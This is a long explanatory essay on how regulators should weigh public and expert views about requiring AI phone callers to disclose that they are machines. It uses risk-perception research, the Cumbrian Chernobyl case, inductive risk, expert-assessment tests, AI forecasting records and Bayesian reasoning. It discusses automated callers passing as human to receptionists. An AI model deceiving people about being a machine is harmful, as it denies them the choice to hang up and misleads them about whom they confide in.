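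People may also fail to notice the problem. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios about failures of a fictional chatbot. Participants widely recognised failures that show in the output, such as invented facts, but often missed those that come from developers' earlier choices, such as how a company collects its data. Letting a machine pass as human is also a developer's choice, and when it works, nothing in the conversation reveals it. If few people complain before a news story about the practice and many do afterwards, they may not have noticed it earlier, and the outcry wouldn't show that they were being fickle.

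A notice at the start of the call directly changes several of the qualities. The receptionist knows an AI is calling and can hang up, so staying on the line is closer to a choice, even if the notice prevents no fraud. How much these changes matter depends on whether such qualities belong in a judgment of risk at all.

### Error, omitted considerations or culture

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks ordinary people make many mistakes about risk and that law should usually follow the statistics instead. His 2002 review of Slovic's work begins with a comparison the US Environmental Protection Agency made in the late 1980s. The public was very worried about hazardous waste and hardly worried about radon gas in homes, while the agency's specialists thought radon was the greater danger. His explanation is that people judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example, and that they pick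 up fears from one another.

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) provides good evidence for such errors. People in the study overestimated how often rare causes of death occur and underestimated common ones, and they exaggerated some specific causes well beyond that general pattern. People could easily make the same kind of error about how often AI systems defraud people, since one vivid case of fraud with a cloned voice is easier to remember than thousands of dull calls about opening hours.

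Slovic, who co-wrote that paper, accepts that people misjudge frequencies but denies that this explains the whole disagreement. He argues that the public's idea of risk includes catastrophe, control and fairness, which death counts omit, and that choosing to measure risk in deaths is itself a value judgment. The nuclear results support this view, because the League members and students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk while expecting it to cause few deaths in an ordinary year.

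Sunstein answers that ratings of dread and control may be effects of people's fear rather than reasons for it. Someone who is already frightened of nuclear power may call it uncontrollable because they are frightened. Experiments on the affect heuristic give this some support, since they show one feeling shaping several ratings. Sunstein also suspects that "voluntary" often stands for something more specific, such as how difficult or expensive a risk is to avoid, which analysts could measure directly. On this view, specialists and the public are closer on disclosure than they first appear. A receptionist who would rather not deal with machines can easily avoid one by hanging up, but only after learning that the caller is a machine. So even an analyst who ignores dread has a reason to give disclosure some value.

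Neither account explains well why members of the public disagree so much with each other. *Fear of Democracy* (2006), by Dan Kahan, Slovic and others, argues that people fit their beliefs about danger to the kind of society they favour. Under this theory, called cultural cognition, individualists tend to doubt dangers that would justify regulation, and egalitarians tend to believe in them. If so, a regulator who treats one side's fears as simple errors is taking sides in an argument about how to live. Sunstein replied that a belief about facts can be false whatever its cultural origin, and that its origin is no reason to base policy on it. He seems right about the facts. If someone supports notices because they stop fraud, it matters whether the notices actually stop it. But accurate fraud figures won't settle how far the state should interfere in a phone call, and Kahan thinks people are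 really arguing about that kind of question.

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, looked for these cultural differences in views on AI. In 2021 they surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 master's students who had just taken a graduate AI course and who served as the study's experts. They asked about AI in general and about six uses, including medical diagnosis, predictive policing and weapons. They also measured individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology, with four questions on each.

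All four values were important predictors of attitudes to AI. People who distrust technology would be expected to distrust AI, so individualism and egalitarianism are the better test of Kahan's theory. In its statistical model, the team assumed that values shape views on AI and not the reverse. This is plausible, because few people become egalitarians as a result of their views on AI, but surveys taken at one time can't prove it.

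The students supported using AI more than the public did, but they were no more supportive of regulating it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also found that people who expected more benefit from AI were more willing to see it used, but expected benefit did not drive their views on governance. If the same is true of disclosure, a company that convinces people its phone assistant is useful shouldn't expect them to stop asking for a notice.

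Kahan and colleagues apply their theory to experts too. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that scientists' views on risk varied with their gender, employer and political values, and that specialists were unusually tolerant of risks from their own field. Employers seem to matter in AI as well, since Pew's university experts trusted companies much less than its company experts did. This doesn't show that values sway experts as much as everyone else. The risk professionals of 1979 followed the death estimates so closely that their values can't have had much influence on their scores. But AI specialists have no comparable count of harms from undisclosed machines, so their values can affect their judgments more.

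The three accounts predict different reactions to accurate figures. If the public disagrees with specialists because it misjudges how often undisclosed machines cause harm, the figures should bring its view closer to theirs. If people value control and choice for their own sake, many will accept the figures and still want disclosure. If Kahan is right, individualists and egalitarians will interpret the same figures differently, and the gap between them may not narrow.

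## Working out whether the public is misinformed or asking a different question

People who ask for a rule that specialists think unnecessary may have their facts wrong, or they may care about something the specialists' facts don't address. A developer or regulator needs to know which, because information can correct a mistake but can't settle what people should care about. Scientists have often attributed such demands to ignorance, and the AI researchers surveyed by University College London still tend to. Ignorance has been a poor general explanation, though some demands do rest on mistakes.

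### How the deficit model has fared

In 1985 a group led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer argued in the Royal Society's *The Public Understanding of Science* that hostility to science was weakening British industry and that scientists had a duty to communicate with the public. The sociologist Brian Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), took this as a sign that scientists and officials were anxious about the public's failure to absorb "correct" messages about risk. That is a little unfair to Bodmer's group, which wrote that wider understanding "will not automatically lead to a consensus" about what to do.

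Still, the group could mistake a different question for a misunderstanding. In a passage on why people need to understand risk, it contrasted the alarm over a 1-in-100,000 chance of deformity from a whooping-cough vaccine with some parents' willingness to accept a 1-in-10 chance of having a child with a genetic abnormality. Parents can understand both numbers and still react this way, because deciding whether to expose a healthy child to a danger is different from deciding whether to have a child at all.

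The deficit model lost official favour in Britain around 2000. A House of Lords committee, set up amid disputes over genetically modified crops and BSE (mad cow disease), concluded that the relationship between science and the public was in crisis, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology (2000). *Fill the knowledge gap and rebuild trust in science* (2000), a Times Higher Education editorial, took the committee's message to be that scientists had "as much to learn as they have to communicate". The BSE dispute was hard to blame on public ignorance, because people who doubted the official message were closer to the truth than those who believed it. Officials had firmly reassured people that beef was safe, and the BSE inquiry later judged this a significant error that had damaged public confidence, as the Health Foundation records.

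The Lords changed the policy without measuring how much knowledge matters. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) measured this in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* by pooling 193 national surveys from 40 countries. The surveys included short quizzes, with questions such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves. The team compared people of the same age, gender and education to see whether those with higher scores viewed science more favourably.

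People with higher knowledge scores had only slightly more favourable attitudes. Across all topics, a score one standard deviation higher went with an attitude 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. For general science knowledge and attitudes to science in general, the figure was 0.14. At that rate, someone who knows more science than 84% of the population would be expected to view it more favourably than about 56%, compared with 50% for someone of average knowledge.

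The topic matters too. General knowledge had almost no connection with attitudes to genetically modified food, and knowledge of biology and genetics had a small one, about 0.07 by the study's coefficients. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues have since found a positive correlation between knowledge and attitudes in all but one of 144 countries (*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, 2024). The link is real, but Allum's figures suggest it is far too weak to explain most opposition to a technology.

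These are correlations, though, and nobody in the pooled surveys received a correction. A quiz about lasers also doesn't test for the particular mistakes that may be behind a demand. For example, a restaurant owner might want automated callers to identify themselves because the owner believes half of those callers' bookings end in no-shows. If the true rate turned out to be the same as for human callers, the owner would have less reason to want the notice. A good score on a test of how neural networks work wouldn't show whether the owner had the no-show rate right.

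### The sheep farmers and the scientists

Wynne's best-known evidence against the deficit model comes from interviews with sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto these hills. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible. But on 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and said the ban would last about three weeks.

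The forecast had a sensible basis. The radiation-protection specialist Anne Nisbet (2026) explains in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that lambs excrete about half their caesium every 12 days. In May, officials had found Cumbrian lamb with 1,500 becquerels of radiocaesium per kilogram, against a limit of 1,000. If it took in no more caesium, a lamb at that level would fall below the limit in about a week, and even one that started near 3,400 would do so in about three weeks.

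But the lambs did take in more caesium. The scientists had expected new grass to be clean because research on lowland clay had found that clay binds caesium and keeps it out of plants. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile and roots can absorb it, so it kept passing into the grass and then into the sheep. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely, and it didn't lift the last restrictions until 2012.

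Nothing in Wynne's account suggests that the farmers spotted the error about soil. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known how long the caesium would last and had warned the government, but that advisers from the physical sciences had ignored them. They said this with hindsight, but if they were right, the government could have avoided the mistake by listening to different scientists.

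The farmers knew about sheep and grazing. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer, but there was so little of it that one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days". Scientists also fenced sheep into plots treated with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, to test whether it would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later abandoned the work for that reason. Farmers who took the official advice to wait before selling could lose their compensation, because they hadn't sold within the set period.

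The farmers were less clearly right about where the caesium came from. Many blamed Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Government scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes showed it came from Chernobyl. The ratio was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. Officials later admitted that only about half the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. So the scientists had been too quick to clear Sellafield, and the farmers who thought none of the caesium came from Chernobyl were also wrong.

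When Wynne's team asked farmers why they doubted the isotope evidence, many talked about the secrecy after the 1957 fire. The researchers at first thought this didn't answer the question, then realised the farmers were explaining why they didn't believe the people presenting the evidence, so a clearer lecture on isotopes would not have helped much.

Wynne argues that the farmers were defending their identity as a skilled community, which the scientists threatened by ignoring what the farmers knew. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review of a book containing the study, doubted that the case needed this interpretation. Much of the farmers' distrust has a simpler explanation, which is that the same experts had been wrong twice in two months, had admitted no mistake and had cost the farmers money. Either way, the farmers had reasons for distrust that did not depend on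 misunderstanding the science.

The farmers were lay people in radiation science but experts in hill farming, and they did best where their own work was relevant, so the case doesn't show that lay people usually know better than scientists. Wynne also doesn't count how often the farmers were wrong, and accepts that some probably expected too much of science in an emergency. In a dispute over automated calls, the nearest equivalent to the farmers is a receptionist. Engineers should consult receptionists about how bookings go wrong, because they know more about it than a random member of the public does.

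Wynne's later paper, *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008), argues that experts and the public often disagree about what the issue is, and that the extent of lay expertise was never the main point. If officials decide in advance that a dispute is about risk, they tend to explain any dissent as ignorance of the risk.

### What "unnecessary" takes for granted

Before announcing that the ban would last three weeks, the scientists had to decide whether they were sure enough to say so. If they were wrong, farmers who had planned around the forecast would be harmed. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. How serious that risk is depends on values as well as evidence.

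*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) makes the classic argument that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

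The same applies to a specialist who calls a disclosure rule unnecessary. Let *p* be the probability that undisclosed automated calls do serious harm that a notice would prevent, *H* the net loss from having no rule if the harm is real, and *C* the loss from having a pointless rule if it isn't. Going without the rule has an expected loss of *pH*, and adopting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*, so the rule is unnecessary only if *p* is less than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, that threshold is 50%. If missing a real harm is nine times worse, it is 10%. Two specialists can therefore agree on the evidence, both put the probability at 20%, and still disagree about whether the rule is needed.

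One reply is that scientists should report the probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner answered that "the probability is 20%" is itself a claim that scientists must accept on imperfect evidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. Even if they are right, reporting a probability leaves the regulator to do most of the weighing between the two mistakes. A specialist who says only "unnecessary" has already weighed them, often without saying how.

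People can't use inductive risk to justify believing whatever suits their values. *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, by the philosopher Heather Douglas, argues that values can't be wholly excluded from scientific reasoning, but distinguishes using them to decide how much evidence is enough from using them in place of evidence. On this view, a campaigner who hates the idea of machines posing as people can reasonably demand strong evidence that the practice is harmless, but can't treat that hatred as evidence of harm. Likewise, a company can't treat the cost of a disclosure notice as evidence that nobody needs one.

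The formula also leaves out anyone who would want the notice even if *p* were zero. Counting these people requires asking supporters of the notice why they want it.

### Sorting a demand into its parts

A demand can combine a claim of fact, a claim about values, distrust of whoever is in charge, and a personal or commercial interest. Each has its own test:

| Part of the demand | How to recognise it | What to do about it |
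| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim of fact | The person would drop the demand if the claim proved false | Check the claim and correct whichever side is wrong |
| Claim about values | The demand survives even if the person grants the specialists' facts | Find out how widely people share it and debate it openly |
| Distrust | The person would believe a finding from an independent body but not from the company | Bring in outside checks and admit past mistakes |
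| Interest | The person stands to gain or lose from the rule | Have them declare it and seek evidence from people without that stake |

The interviewer should begin with an open question, such as "What would bother you about not being told?" Asking how dangerous undisclosed machines are would assume that danger is the issue. The interviewer should then go through the person's factual claims one at a time, asking whether they would still want the rule if that claim were false. If they would, they have another reason for wanting it.

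People can't always identify their own reasons, so a regulator should check their answers with an experiment. It could give accurate figures to a random half of a sample and see whether that half supports the rule less than the other half does. To help separate distrust from disagreement about the facts, it could name the company as the source for some of that half and an independent laboratory for the rest. If support is lower only among people who were told the figures came from the laboratory, distrust of the company is part of the problem.

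It is hard to repair distrust with announcements. Nisbet reports that relations in Cumbria improved when farmers helped monitoring teams measure their sheep and discussed the results with them. Scientists from a local research institute earned a good reputation by speaking plainly and being open about uncertainty. The farmers still distrusted central government, so this approach helped only the people who took part in it. A company that makes automated calls could similarly let businesses help design a test of its error rate and have an outside body publish the results.

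Interests need careful handling as an explanation, because people don't always believe what benefits them. Many of the Cumbrian farmers blamed Sellafield even though they had economic reasons not to. A long history of local contamination would have been bad for lamb sales, and some farmers had relatives who worked at the plant.

The same questions should be put to specialists. A specialist who opposes a notice may have evidence that it doesn't reduce fraud, think constant interruptions are worse than an occasional pretence, distrust regulators, or work for a company that would have to give the notice.

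### "I want to know whether this is a machine"

Suppose a receptionist at a hair salon wants to be told when a booking call is automated because she thinks machines get more bookings wrong. The relevant evidence is the error rate for machines and for people making the same kind of call. Engineers can supply the machine's figures, and salons can check them against who turns up. But a notice may be useful even if the machine's average error rate is low. Software might make fewer mistakes than people but different ones, such as confusing two similar dates, and a receptionist who knew the caller was a machine could read the date back. In that case, a specialist who cited only the average would have missed the reason for wanting a notice.

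The receptionist might instead object to being deceived. Error rates are then irrelevant, and the engineers who measured them have no special authority. Knowing what the receptionist counts as deception would be more useful. Someone who objects only to a lifelike voice with "um"s in it might be satisfied with an obviously robotic one, while someone who thinks failing to mention that the caller is an AI is also deceptive would want an explicit statement. Surveys can establish how many people hold each view, but whether the objection justifies a legal duty is a moral question.

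A patient phoning a clinic may also ask whether they are talking to an AI so they can decide what to keep private. That decision involves both facts and values. The patient needs to know who will see the conversation and how long the clinic will keep it, and privacy engineers and data-protection lawyers are the right experts to ask. Knowing that the call is with an AI doesn't answer either question, because the clinic might record calls with human staff as well, or delete the automated ones within minutes. If privacy is the whole concern, a notice about recording could meet the demand better than a notice about AI. But some patients may not want to describe their symptoms to a machine, whatever happens to the recording, and they need to know what they are talking to.

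If the receptionist distrusts the company behind the call, its accuracy figures and privacy promises will do little to reassure them, even if they are true. The relevant evidence is audits by people the company doesn't control and its record of keeping promises. Who employs the auditors may matter a good deal. A 2026 Royal Society report that revisits Bodmer's cites a British survey in which 87% of people trusted university scientists, but scientists in industry and government were trusted less. Distrust also weakens the notice itself, because someone who thinks the company lies may also doubt that it labels all its calls, and needs a way to check.

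The receptionist may also fear soon losing the job to similar software. That is a legitimate concern, and labour economists would know more about it than engineers or ethicists. But it is a poor argument for a notice, because an automated caller threatens the job just as much when it says that it is automated.

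## Judging how far each side can be believed

A regulator who has picked out the factual claims in a dispute still has to decide whom to believe. Few regulators can rerun an experiment on notices or search a company's call logs, so they mostly have to judge the people making the claims. Philosophers and sociologists have proposed tests for doing this without specialist training. These tests work well on narrow claims, such as "a notice doubles the number of hang-ups", but badly on broad verdicts, such as "disclosure is unnecessary".

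### Tests a non-specialist can apply

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other, and listed five kinds of evidence. In a dispute over automated calls they might look like this:

| Evidence | Example | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The experts' arguments | One side answers each objection and the other never does | A practised debater can seem better informed than they are |
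| Agreement from other experts | Most people who have tested notices report the same result | They may all be relying on one study |
| Ratings and credentials | Other psychologists rate the person's experiments highly | A whole field can share a bias |
| Interests | One expert works for the company that makes the calls | Both experts may have a stake |
| Track record | An earlier forecast of hang-ups proved right | Outsiders often can't find the record |

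Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence, but a novice who doesn't understand a field seems unable to tell which of an expert's past answers were right. He answered that a claim can be out of a novice's reach at one time and obvious at another. Few people in 2000 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see. A forecast of how many people will hang up on an automated call can be checked in the same way, but "this rule is unnecessary" can't, because its truth never becomes something anyone can simply observe.

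Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, offers a checklist for members of the public with a high-school education and a web browser. They should ask whether the speaker does research in the field, has been honest, and responds to criticism. In Anderson's example, someone who denies evolution says that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that the denier has not responded to the criticism.

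Anderson also advises lay people to suspend judgment until most of the trustworthy experts agree, and then to accept the consensus. Her main case was climate change, where a web search turns up surveys of experts and reviews of their papers. There is no such survey of specialists on disclosure, so a regulator can't cite a consensus on either side.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, argues for giving up the problem of how novices should choose between experts. A regulator can't do that, because leaving things as they are is also a decision. But regulators can ask for experts' records and commission an empirical trial, which makes them better placed than Goldman's typical novice, a juror who has to choose between two expert witnesses and can't research their records.

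### What knowing about models qualifies someone to say

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, distinguish kinds of expertise that people tend to confuse. Someone with contributory expertise can add to the work of a field. Someone with interactional expertise can hold an informed conversation with its practitioners but can't do the work. Referred expertise is experience in one field that helps a person in another, as when a physicist manages a large project in a branch of physics new to them.

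An engineer who builds voice systems has contributory expertise in how often those systems mishear a date. The same engineer has at best referred expertise, from running other kinds of experiments, in whether people trust a caller less after a notice. The psychologists who test notices on people are the contributory experts on that question. Collins and Evans conclude that scientists speaking outside their specialty should count as ordinary citizens, and that treating them as authorities has often done damage.

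Knowing how a model works therefore doesn't settle most of the claim that disclosure is unnecessary. Someone could understand every layer of a neural network without knowing whether receptionists mind being fooled by one. Even someone who could predict exactly what the software will say next couldn't tell from that what the person on the other end will do. Whether people's wishes justify a duty to disclose is a value judgment, and Anderson holds that scientists have no special expertise in value judgments and that ordinary people may criticise scientific work for leaving out values that matter.

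Collins and Evans also reject the phrase "lay expertise". They argue that the Cumbrian sheep farmers were experts without certificates, and that such experts belong to small groups with unusual experience.

How confident people sound is a poor guide to how far they can be believed. Collins and Evans observe that researchers close to a scientific dispute stay unsure for longer than colleagues who follow it from outside, because the outsiders rely on summaries that leave out the doubts. So an engineer who has read that "labels don't work" may sound more certain than the psychologist who ran the experiment.

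The weak point of their scheme is that it starts after someone has decided which fields are relevant, and they admit they have almost nothing to say about that choice. People who disagree about disclosure are often disagreeing about which fields are relevant.

### Track records

The best-documented track records in AI are for forecasts of how fast it will improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

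| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
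| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd made the first two forecasts for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which was set up to collect monthly predictions from 339 experts. The largest miss came from a separate group of more than 1,000 published AI researchers. In December 2024, their median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

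Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a different survey, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Others overestimated progress. The scenario *AI 2027* described extremely fast progress, and two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. They later raised that estimate to 75%. Todd still considers *AI 2027* one of the more accurate forecasts.

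A forecaster's record also depends on how it is scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks well-known public predictions as hits or misses. Only one of the five it had settled by August was a hit. This is weak evidence of hype, because the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and its scoring treats a forecast that is off by one year the same as one that is off by thirty. Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders said something was six months away, it took six to 18 months.

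One of the site's misses is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Hinton helped invent the methods behind modern AI, but that didn't enable him to predict how hospitals would use them. Most forecasters, including many who badly underestimated the technology, correctly expected it to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now. Predicting what AI can do seems to be a different skill from predicting how people will use it.

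A good record of forecasting AI progress therefore supports some claims about disclosure and not others. When a specialist says nobody needs a notice because people can hear that the caller is a machine, the record is relevant because the claim is partly a forecast of how lifelike the voices will become, and such forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. The record is of little help in judging whether people will resent a notice.

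A good forecasting record doesn't show that someone can predict the effects of a rule. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election, from conditional ones, such as how a particular winner would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Alexander notes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and asks how far that success extends to conditional ones. "What will happen to fraud if we require a notice?" is a conditional question. It is also harder to score, because without a trial the regulator sees only what happens with the rule or what happens without it.

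### Who gains from the answer

Goldman reports that among studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could be innocent, since companies may choose to study the drugs they expect to do well. Still, without other information about the study, a favourable result is weaker evidence if a drug company paid for it.

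Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked AI practitioners and the public whether companies should be allowed to train AI on publicly available work without the copyright holders' consent. Among practitioners, 31% were in favour, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest a possible conflict of interest, because practitioners have well-paid jobs and could build products faster without asking permission. They also offer explanations that don't involve self-interest. Practitioners may know how slow and expensive licensing is, or worry about competitors in countries with looser laws.

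We can't use the survey to choose between these, because it combined academics and company staff into one group of practitioners and so doesn't show whether the people with most to gain were the keenest. The sample is also weak. After removing some respondents, Loakman and Lin had 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public. They had recruited respondents through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and a site where people answer each other's surveys. Most respondents were European, more than half were millennials, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI.

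If these had been random samples, the 27-point gap would have had a margin of error of about 11 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the way people were recruited might. On a similar question in University College London's much larger survey, the gap between researchers and the public disappeared among people who gave an opinion. The 31% and 4% are better treated as a reason to ask about interests than as a measurement of them.

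Among the practitioners, 64% opposed training without consent, although a ban would make their work harder. People have no selfish reason to invent an opinion that goes against their own interests. Members of the public can have interests too. An illustrator whose pictures are in the training data has as much at stake as an engineer, and a receptionist who fears for their job may exaggerate how many bookings the machine gets wrong. A stake is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't make a claim false. The same caution applies when a company makes claims to legislators.

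### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Anderson counts it against researchers if they refuse to share their data "for no good reason". AI companies often have a reason, but outsiders may be unable to tell how good it is. A recent example from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, involves Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if it was 1.3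 or 3 times as fast.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

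Even so, the public learned more from the arrangement than it had from the company. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. The company's central estimate there was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

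METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It also depends on companies for access, which gives it a mild reason to stay on good terms with them. For an earlier evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) records that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Readers know this only because METR published the terms, and an evaluator that doesn't publish its terms deserves less trust.

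A company that makes automated calls might similarly tell a regulator that disclosure notices cut its bookings by a fifth, but keep the data to itself. Google gave no figures in 2018 when it talked about people hanging up on a robotic voice. But results from a trial of notices would hardly help a rival build a better model, so secrecy is much harder to justify there than in Anthropic's case. If the company still won't publish, the regulator can ask for an outside evaluator who sees everything and is free to say what the company withheld.

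### How far a verdict should change one's mind

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why an expert's verdict can be worth very little. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that notices do nothing to reduce fraud, and a specialist then says that they do nothing. How far the regulator should move from 50% depends on how likely the specialist was to say this if it was true, compared with if it was false. If the specialist was about as likely to say it either way, the regulator should stay close to 50%.

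Say that a company's engineer would give this verdict with probability 0.9 if it was true and 0.6 if it was false. The regulator's new probability is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60%.

An independent researcher would call a notice useless with probability 0.8 if it was useless and 0.2 if it was not. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 80%, that a notice the researcher calls useless really is. The engineer is more likely than the researcher to recognise a useless notice, but this adds little weight to the engineer's verdict, because the engineer calls most notices useless.

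Suppose the engineer instead says that notices reduce fraud. The engineer would say this with probability 0.1 if notices did nothing and 0.4 if they worked, so the probability that they do nothing falls from 50% to 20%. It would fall by the same amount if the researcher said so. A biased source can therefore be as informative as a neutral one when it speaks against its bias.

These probabilities are invented, and a regulator will rarely have good figures for a real person. A rough guess still helps, and it should be based on track records and funding. The calculation applies only to the claim about fraud. Someone who concludes that the *rule* is unnecessary is also judging which mistake would be worse, which is the problem of inductive risk, and being reliable about fraud doesn't make them right about that.

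The number of experts who agree can mislead in a similar way. Ten engineers like the first one would raise the probability from 50% to about 98% if they reached their verdicts independently, but only to 60% if they were all repeating one study they had read. Goldman shows this with the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false, so followers who would agree either way add none, however many there are.

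Most real cases fall in between. Suppose a second engineer checks the first engineer's study, and would endorse it with probability 0.9 if its conclusion was right and 0.75 if it was wrong. The second endorsement raises the regulator's probability from 60% to about 64%. Goldman thinks it is often fair to presume some independence among scientists, because they criticise each other's work, but he denies that the larger of two groups must be more credible. Agreement among a few researchers who ran separate experiments can be stronger evidence than agreement among many people who read the same summary.

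AP (2026), Bot Mutiny and Brinsa all reported that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast. All three took the figure from METR, whose evidence came largely from Anthropic, so someone who read the reports might think the figure was better confirmed than it was.

### Testing the public the same way

Members of the public are individually less reliable than specialists on most technical questions, but there are many more of them. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that greater numbers can compensate for lower individual reliability. His jury theorem concerns a group that votes between two answers, one of them correct. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and that likelihood approaches certainty as the group grows.

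If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, it is right more than 99% of the time. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and a larger crowd does even worse.

A regulator therefore needs to know whether people's chance of being right is above or below 50%, which varies with the question. Receptionists asked whether automated callers usually get the date right can draw on their own experience, so their chance is probably above 50%. It may well be below 50% for people asked whether cloned-voice fraud is more common than a less vivid kind of fraud, because people consistently overestimate vivid dangers.

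The other difficulty is that voters may not judge independently. If all 101 copy their answer from one newspaper column, the majority is right only 55% of the time, the same as a single voter. In a milder and more realistic case, a memorable news story misleads people on three questions in ten, so that each voter is right only 41% of the time on those and 61% of the time on the other seven. Each voter's average is still 55%, but the majority is right only about 70% of the time, because it is nearly always wrong on those three questions. Asking a million people instead of 101 wouldn't improve on 70%.

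Todd's comparison suggests that errors about AI are shared in this way. The public, the superforecasters and the AI experts all erred in the same direction in their forecasts. If their errors had been independent, the forecasts that were too low would have roughly cancelled those that were too high. The theorem also applies to specialists, so a panel whose members trained in the same departments and read the same papers may be less reliable than its size suggests.

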